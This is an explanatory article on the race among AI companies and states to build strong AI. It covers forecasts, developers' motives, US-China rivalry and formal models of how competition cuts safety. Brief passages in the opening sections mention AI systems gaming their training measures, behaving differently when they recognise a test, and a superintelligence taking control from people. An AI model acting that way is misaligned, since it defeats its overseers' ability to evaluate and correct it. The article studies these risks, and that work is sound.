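# The race to build strong AI, and the hope that AI will reduce other existential threats

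## What is the AI race, and what is hoped from it?

The AI race is the competition among companies and states to build artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work. The companies include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and the leading states are the United States and China. Many of the people who build these systems also think they are dangerous. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of AI scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

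One reason people give for continuing to build strong AI is that it could protect humanity from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. If they are right, delay could lead to more deaths, and conceivably to human extinction. But hurrying could carry the same risks if it makes the AI itself harder to control.

### The main terms

Strong AI is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as human experts. The term covers what most of the literature calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), and anything more capable. Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and of forecasters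 with strong track records, uses a more detailed test so that its panel could apply it. The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that could prove theorems no mathematician has been able to prove would still fail this test if it managed a purchasing department badly, or managed it well at ten times the cost of human labour.

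Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. It might follow strong AI quickly, because AI systems that can do AI research can help build better systems, which can then do the research better still. Researchers call this cycle an intelligence explosion, and they disagree about whether it would continue for long.

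Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern system by rewarding behaviour that scores well on some measure, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. The measure only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find ways to score well that their developers did not anticipate. Training also rewards what a system does, whatever its reasons, and many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour in the outside world. Testing is of limited help because the most advanced systems can frequently recognise a test and sometimes behave differently in one.

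An AI system can do harm without malice. Rendall and colleagues borrow an illustration from Stephen Hawking, in which an engineer floods a valley for a hydroelectric scheme without having anything against the ants that live there. A system that plans well can also do harm whether or not it is conscious.

An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. For example, a superintelligence that permanently took control of the world away from people would be an existential disaster, even if it killed nobody. A catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm from which humanity could still recover, such as a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people but left enough survivors to rebuild.

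The US Congress defines existential risk a little differently. Under the definitions it adopted in 2022, which the policy scholar Roger Pielke quotes in *Global Existential Risks*, only extinction counts as existential, and serious worldwide harm to civilization counts as a global catastrophe. A Senate bill on the subject, held by the government archive GovInfo, lists these threats: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden changes of climate, and emerging technologies. AI belongs to the last category, though it might also remove some of the other threats.

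### The argument in six steps

The reasoning that connects the race to these other threats runs as follows.

1. Several actors can build strong AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a count from 2020 that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though far fewer are serious contenders.
2. They want different things from it, among them profit, national power and safety.
3. So no single actor's caution settles what happens. If one laboratory stops, the others can carry on.
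4. Strong AI could reduce other existential threats, for example by speeding up the design of vaccines or the checking of arms-control agreements.
5. Competition makes the AI itself more dangerous, because building it without regard for safety is faster than building it safely.
6. The question is which effect is larger: the protection in step 4 or the added danger in step 5.

The third step holds even if every developer means well. Suppose ten laboratories each estimate, honestly but with some error, how dangerous it would be to switch on a new system. Nine decide to wait, but the one with the lowest estimate goes ahead, so the most optimistic error in the group determines the outcome for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

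The fourth step covers a wide range of hopes. For peace alone, Rendall and colleagues mention economic growth that eases the tensions behind conflicts, better monitoring of treaties, fewer wars caused by misreading the other side, and new ways for states to make promises they cannot break. They weigh these against the automation of warfare and the fear that a rival is about to pull ahead, and they are not optimists. This step also does not by itself justify racing, because strong AI that arrived ten years later, from developers in no hurry, could design the same vaccines. A race brings the date forward, so the hope supports racing only to the extent that the years in between are dangerous and AI would make them less so.

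Some people also doubt the fifth step. *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out the general worry that competition can force everyone into a result nobody wants. For example, if a company uses a safer but more expensive pesticide, it loses its customers to a rival that uses the cheap one, so the cheap one ends up on the fields anyway. The pressure would get worse if every company had AI that found still more profitable pesticides, including some whose harms are harder to trace. But Katja Grace and the page's other contributors add that they know of no case in which such pressure has done harm on an existential scale, and that AI might also relieve it. For instance, developers race hardest when they are unsure who is ahead, so better information about their relative positions could reduce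 the pressure to race.

### How a race differs from ordinary competition

A race is a competition in which each developer expects a large gain from arriving first, or a large loss from arriving after a rival. Most markets are different, since the company with the second-best phone still sells phones. President Trump expressed this expectation about AI as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It comes mainly from the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds itself up. A lead of a few months at the right moment could then widen until the leader can dominate everyone else, which strategists call a decisive advantage.

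The winner of the race may not gain a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent, and other analysts think that spies would soon erase any lead. But two states that each expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage will race even if they are wrong. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China currently believes this, at least about superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could convince it.

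People often compare the race to build strong AI to an arms race. In a classic arms race, both sides spend heavily on weapons and neither gains on the other. Both would be better off if neither had spent anything, but a side that stops alone will lose, so each keeps spending. For AI, this seems to imply that a responsible developer has to keep building because a reckless one will.

Grace, who also surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, disputed that lesson in TIME in May 2023. She pointed out that somebody could in principle pull ahead and win a classic arms race, but with AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself". Rushing may therefore be the losing move, because if no competitor controls the resulting system, all of them lose to it, including the one that built it.

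Grace's preferred picture is a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and decides to sprint first because they would be more careful than Bob. The problem is that Bob might run anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful sprint has a 10% chance of breaking the ice and Bob's sprint has a 20% chance. If the careful runner's start persuades Bob to stay put, the danger falls from 20% to 10%, so sprinting helped. If Bob runs anyway, and either of them can break the ice, the chance that it holds is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The danger has then risen to 28%, even though the first runner was more careful than Bob.

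Much therefore depends on particulars, and Grace names several: how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one developer's safety work protects everybody, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, how much the danger grows with each additional developer, and how the others respond. Grace also separates the developers' interests from the public's. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, but it matters enormously to the researchers and investors who stand to gain fame and money, and they decide how fast to go. In Grace's view, developers can also change the situation they face by talking to each other, making commitments that others can check, and lobbying governments for rules.

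How persuasive this argument is depends on how hard one expects alignment to be. Someone who expects it to be easy sees an ordinary arms race with an unusually large prize. Grace's 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers suggests that many do not share this confidence. Nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence, if built, would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. The risk of losing control of AI adds to the older dangers of an arms race. A country that races can still be overtaken, or frighten its rival into a war.

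### How near strong AI is

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The group means roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

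Lifland and colleagues were influenced most by an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI itself, which Lifland and colleagues calculate is a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given under a 4% chance of an acceleration at least that large by November. They then projected the trend forward in several ways, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. The agreement is a bit less impressive than it looks, because much of the evidence concerns a single company and the forecasters have not yet worked out why their earlier model went wrong.

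Others close to the field give similar figures. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees. He discussed the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published in late November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mostly about whether better AI can keep improving AI research by large factors on a fixed stock of computer chips and a roughly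 fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence that it can is too weak to justify high confidence.

Broader panels have expected AGI to arrive later. When the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert sees a 50% chance of it happening by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these by the 80% gives very roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The survey's demanding definition of AGI explains some of the gap between these forecasts and the others.

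But the panel also underestimated the pace of progress on a question that could be checked quickly. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a wider pattern of underestimation by comparing forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

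A date like 2040 remains possible, since a run of forecasts that were too slow does not prove that the fast ones are now right. But Erdil and Kokotajlo differed less about what to do than about dates. Both thought that even the lower probability calls for a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well will require a treaty.

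## Who is pursuing strong AI, and what does each of them want?

### Seventy-two projects in 2020

*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. The survey searched journals, conference papers, a database of companies and the code-sharing site GitHub for every group openly trying to build AGI. Most were small. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer, and only four had about fifty or more: DeepMind, OpenAI and two projects based in Lausanne that aimed to simulate the brain.

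The researchers also sorted the projects by their stated goals, and a project could have more than one. Thirty-eight wanted to benefit humanity and 26 wanted to advance knowledge. Five had transhumanist goals, such as helping people move beyond their biological limits. Three hoped to protect nature for its own sake, and three hoped to help animals. The researchers could not identify a goal for 18 projects. Companies tended to cite benefiting humanity, while universities tended to cite advancing knowledge.

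Only three projects gave profit as a goal, although 45 of the 72 belonged to companies. Some of the other 42 were probably interested in money too, since several were already marketing AGI as a future product. Three companies, however, explicitly rejected profit as a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues caution that their results on goals are looser than the rest of the survey.

In 2020 the field still looked more like a scattered scientific community than a race between powers, and governments played a small part in it. Only two projects were entirely within a government, both at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Nine projects had military connections, mostly grants for basic research. There was no public sign that any armed force was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though a secret programme would not have been visible. The United States led 32 projects and China led five, and Americans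 took part in six of the nine projects with a Chinese presence. DeepMind and OpenAI were working together on safety research.

### The field in late 2026

Since the survey appeared, a few very large organisations have moved well ahead of the rest. Both brain-simulation projects have ended. OpenAI and DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, are still among the leaders, and Anthropic, founded later, has joined them. Meta and SpaceXAI, which grew out of Elon Musk's company xAI, are also building frontier models, meaning models close to the most capable in existence. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.

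Governments have also become more involved. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large state AGI projects, so they thought states might mainly regulate the research. Instead, the American government now promotes the industry, buys from it, and treats the success of American companies as a national goal.

These organisations rarely have only one motive. Their public statements are imperfect evidence of what they want, because the same statements have to please investors, recruits and regulators. How they have spent their money and used their freedom to choose is often better evidence.

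### Profit

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Less than four years later, it set up a for-profit arm because training large models cost more than donors would give. Microsoft alone has since invested $13 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", so systems that met this definition would have an enormous market.

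A developer now needs revenue to pay for computers, even if it has no interest in getting rich. It has to release products that customers will buy and persuade investors that it will not fall behind. So an idealistic company can face much the same commercial pressure as a greedy one.

Meta was already a large business when it began pursuing strong AI. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" that would help each person pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with rivals' plans to automate all valuable work. The promise may well be sincere, but it also suits Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue by showing people advertisements.

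### Discovery, medicine and climate

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, used to describe its plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. One result is AlphaFold, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2023, xAI announced that its aim was to understand the true nature of the universe.

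At the time of the 2020 survey, DeepMind already listed climate change as an important application of AI, as part of helping humanity with its greatest challenges. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in a 2024 essay that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" would eventually become commonplace.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI's largest humanitarian benefits to come from medicine. He hopes for drugs against diseases that nobody has ever treated successfully, and for new types of therapy. But a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulatory system, and Amodei warns that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload" it. If he is right, part of the wait for new medicines depends little on when strong AI arrives.

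The humanitarian motive does not explain a race very well by itself, because people in a race care who wins. Someone who only wants a cure for Alzheimer's disease might hurry, since people die of the disease every year, but they should be delighted if a competitor finds it first.

### National power and military advantage

The American government cares most about who wins. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues treat this as a sign of how far the idea of a race has spread. The idea has support in both parties. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

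Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the last two US administrations have both wanted to win the race but have defined winning differently. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips from October 2022, partly because officials feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage. That fear grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Axios reporters later wrote that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior staff came back to China.

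President Trump's administration kept the language of racing. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in the title, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the plan as calling victory "imperative" for the United States and its allies. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* compares this to the space race, with a single finish line and a single victor. Yet some of the officials responsible did not think the race was to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the administration's lead official on AI, said winning means the world runs on American rather than Chinese technology.

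This disagreement affects whether the US should sell China advanced chips. Selling them is reckless if the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest, but if the countries are competing for market share, refusing to sell gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market at home. Anthropic argues for tight export controls and Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues against them. Each presents its position as the way for America to win.

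Amodei's case for controls is mainly military. In the June essay, he imagines strong AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 100 million inhabitants. Ten million each could work on military strategy, making drones, new weapons and so on. He thinks a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard objects that this leaves out much of what makes a country powerful. A country that designs a better drone still needs the minerals, factories, electricity and trained soldiers to use a million of them. China might have a weaker model but stronger manufacturing. Bauschard agrees that the United States needs capable AI for its defence, but wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to explain which capability China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Amodei could reply that 100 million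 geniuses would soon work out how to build factories. They might, but building them would still take time, and a rival could respond in the meantime.

Companies that sell to armed forces have encouraged the military motive. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir, a defence software company, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts during this period. The budget covers AI of every kind, so it is weak evidence of a military programme to build strong AI.

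### How distrust created new developers

The remaining motive is to keep strong AI out of the hands of somebody worse. Three of the leading American developers exist partly because their founders distrusted an earlier developer.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The following year, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was probably impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015, and Musk has since described its original purpose as a counterweight to Google.

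OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020, and some of its researchers were alarmed by how quickly the company was moving. They left and founded Anthropic in 2021, with Amodei as chief executive. Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. To do that, it has to build models as powerful as the ones its founders were worried about.

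Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later complained that it had become a closed, profit-seeking company under Microsoft's control. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months. He also registered xAI that month.

Each of these decisions is easy to defend on its own, since Google might have been a poor guardian and a safety-minded competitor may have improved the whole industry's habits. Together, though, they turned the founders' distrust of one developer into distrust among four. OpenAI seems to have foreseen the problem. Its 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. It is hard to see which project OpenAI would now accept, since its former staff founded one of its nearest rivals and the owner of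 another sued OpenAI.

Distrust also makes losing the race worse. A developer that only wants cures loses little when a rival finds them, but one that thinks the rival is dangerous loses a great deal. In formal models of races, the size of that loss is called enmity. Amodei, whose distrust extends to the whole industry, worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies" and wants checks on both.

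### Is China in the same race?

Applied to countries, the same reasoning leads to the claim that democracies must build strong AI before China does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Altman and Amodei have both made this claim. It assumes that China is trying to build strong AI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argue in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to justify their own speed. They accept that the US and China are rivals in AI, but argue that China's leaders have not made AGI a national target.

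Much of Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence concerns the Chinese state's spending and plans. The state's broadest AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which transformed every country that adopted them without giving the first one world dominance. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted move to centralise control of the country's computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would require.

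They also cite China's AI governance. Chinese officials have been working on a national AI law since 2023. In February 2025 Chinese AI experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and that summer Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan that called for global cooperation. These steps are weaker evidence than the lack of a crash programme, because a government can sign safety declarations while racing, and some of China's AI rules exist to censor political speech.

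American technology companies and investors have repeatedly cited Chinese competition when seeking public money or looser rules, which is further reason to be suspicious of the American story. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI could not keep up without billions from the government. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its proposals for the Trump administration's Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including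 in its request for looser copyright rules. These companies and investors may still be right, but because they profit from the story, their repeating it adds little evidence for it.

However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. They have had much less money to do it with. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, including its stock market listing, at a time when Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. China's latest Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, also cautiously acknowledges the goal, saying that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

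Chinese models are also good. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, cites a performance gap of just 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, from Stanford University's AI Index. A figure like this depends heavily on which tests are used, and it doesn't show what China is trying to do. Copying may also have helped narrow the gap. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique.

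However, a Chinese company can affect the race without trying to win it. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely if American ones reached superintelligence, much as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. American companies would then feel pursued, whatever the Chinese government intended.

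John Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. This is roughly right for the two governments but fits the companies less well, because the founders of several Chinese laboratories talk much like their American counterparts. It also overstates how consistent Washington has been. If a government is racing to AGI only if it has made AGI its target, then the Trump administration of 2025, with an adviser who thought imminent AGI was a distraction, was not clearly racing either.

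How long China's restraint lasts depends on the reason for it. If Chinese leaders simply see AI as a tool for economic growth, they may keep putting adoption first. But Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that China has fewer advanced chips and less capital, so betting everything on scale would make little sense for its laboratories. If that is the reason, a larger supply of chips could change the strategy. Fear of an American dash for dominance could also change it, which is why Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race a "dangerous fiction". At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, held just as the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about global dominance had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

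### How Chinese commentators see the American slowdown debate

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development. Altman and Musk endorsed it. Amodei also asked the United States to tighten its controls on chips and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. He argued that Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, those projects could dominate democracies militarily.

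Chinese state media focused on the essay's passages about China. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" designed to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of global AI governance. The editorial also treated loss of control of AI as a real danger, saying that excluding China would make it more likely. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has also called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks.

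Other commentators doubted that anyone would slow down. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told Qi that a front-runner whose lead is getting harder to keep will naturally want its rivals to slow down. Ma thought every company wanted this of the others, and predicted that none would do it. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, said that Americans assume other countries will treat them as they would treat others. Qi also noted that American politicians who rejected a slowdown, such as House Speaker Mike Johnson, cited competition with China. The experts in the article therefore saw the two American camps as pursuing the same end.

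A state newspaper chooses its experts, and we can't tell from these comments what China's leaders say in private. The experts also leave out that Amodei was asking American companies to slow down too and give up part of their lead, which counts against the experts' theory. Still, the suspicion has a basis outside propaganda. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Amodei acknowledging that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told ABC News that Beijing's obvious question is what that cooperation would consist of if the United States wants China's help with safety while cutting off its supply of advanced chips.

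## Why do competing goals make a race more dangerous?

Developers who distrust each other will take more risks to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how this happens, in which the danger can become very large even if nobody is naturally reckless. Later researchers have mostly built on the model or argued with it.

### The basic model

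Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which represents its talent, computers and ideas. Each also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level. The other teams' precautions make no difference once the race is won.

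Each team's payoff depends on who wins and what happens next:

- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe
- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe
- 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, whoever the winner is

The letter e stands for enmity, which reflects the teams' goals. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. A company that expects to lose its whole business if a rival wins, or a government that expects to lose its independence, would have a high enmity even if it didn't hate the rival.

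Now suppose there are just two teams, and they know each other's capabilities. How safe will the leader be?

1. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − lead, where the lead is the difference between their capabilities.
2. If it does this, it wins, and its AI is safe with a probability of almost s − lead. That is also its expected payoff.
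3. If it holds back, the leader wins and is safe with probability s. The second team's expected payoff is then (1 − e) × s.
4. So overtaking pays only if s − lead is greater than (1 − e) × s, which means that s is greater than lead ÷ e.
5. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the second team to overtake. It therefore chooses s = lead ÷ e, or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

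Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with a briefer explanation. With a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The teams are equally talented in all three cases, and only their feelings about losing differ.

In the middle case, if the leader starts out completely safe, the second team gets 0.5 by accepting defeat, but nearly 0.8 by cutting its safety to just under 0.8 and winning. So it cuts, the leader cuts in response, and both keep cutting until the leader's safety reaches 0.4. At that point the second team gets 0.2 by accepting defeat and slightly less by overtaking, so it gives up. The leader wins, as it would have if neither team had cut safety, but it gets 0.4 instead of 1, and the second team gets 0.2 instead of 0.5.

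This is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. "Friendly teams make friendly AIs," they write.

Some of their assumptions are extreme. The team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin, and safety never helps a team attract customers. Disaster also hits every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, although a company might well survive a rival's failure. And the teams calculate perfectly. Real people may not, and experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) can test this.

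In this model, a bigger lead either makes the race safer or leaves the danger unchanged. That may not hold if the team behind is desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to control its risks. The state that is behind waits until it has caught up if the hostility is moderate or it isn't very capable, but it has less reason to wait if it is capable and faces a bitter enemy.

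### More competitors

With more teams, Armstrong and colleagues give each one a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A company could be in this position even if it knows exactly how many chips it has, because it may not know how hard strong AI is to build. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s to the team. Cutting safety also raises the chance of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The gain and the added risk balance when s = µ ÷ (e × n).

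With a µ of 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams would run no risk of disaster, three would run a 33% risk, five a 60% risk and ten an 80% risk. A team with many rivals has little reason to be careful, because it will probably lose, and its precautions make no difference if it does.

However, adding teams makes the race safer if talent matters enough and each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

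Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms split the same total, they put a larger share of it into speed.

They also find that once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 300, and otherwise earns its builder 100. The builder loses 60 on average, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that stays out while another builds it loses 120 on average. "They may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins," as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A chief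 executive can therefore sincerely warn about AI, ask for rules that bind everyone, and keep building in the meantime.

The critical size also affects whether restricting firms' resources helps. Giving each firm more computing power or money always brings AGI forward. In a small market it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend enough of the extra on precautions, but in a crowded one it makes AGI more dangerous. If this is right, a limit on chips could make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only a few developers.

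Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies similar reasoning to countries. Standard investment theory predicts that somebody facing extreme uncertainty will wait before committing. The United States and China have instead sped up, even though they acknowledge that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan attributes this to each country trying to move first.

### How a prize speeds everyone up

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* make a single choice about safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how fast laboratories would choose to go during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

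In this model, each of three laboratories decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. The danger grows as the AI becomes more capable and as it advances faster, and it shrinks as safety researchers learn more. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. If they avoid one, a single laboratory wins a commercial prize worth three times what each laboratory keeps regardless. The winner therefore ends up with four times as much as a loser, which Armstrong and colleagues would call an enmity of 0.75. The prize alone creates this enmity, even if the laboratories don't distrust each other.

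A laboratory that speeds up endangers all three laboratories but considers only the danger to itself. It also raises its own chance of winning and lowers the others'. In Gan's main case, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. But if all three speed up by the same amount, their odds stay the same and the danger increases.

Gan compares racing with a common rule, which sets one research share for every laboratory and picks the share that is best for the laboratories as a group:

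| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

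The 18 months and the 75% are illustrative inputs, not findings. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the contest so that three racing laboratories would match it. The model's contribution is to calculate what the same laboratories would do under other arrangements. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

The common rule's research share is only 0.06%, but after 69 months that is more computing power than the laboratories had in total at the start. This is because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, even when research slows, so it grows nearly 3,000-fold. It is hard to believe that the laboratories would keep buying chips at that rate for nearly six years while barely using them to improve their models.

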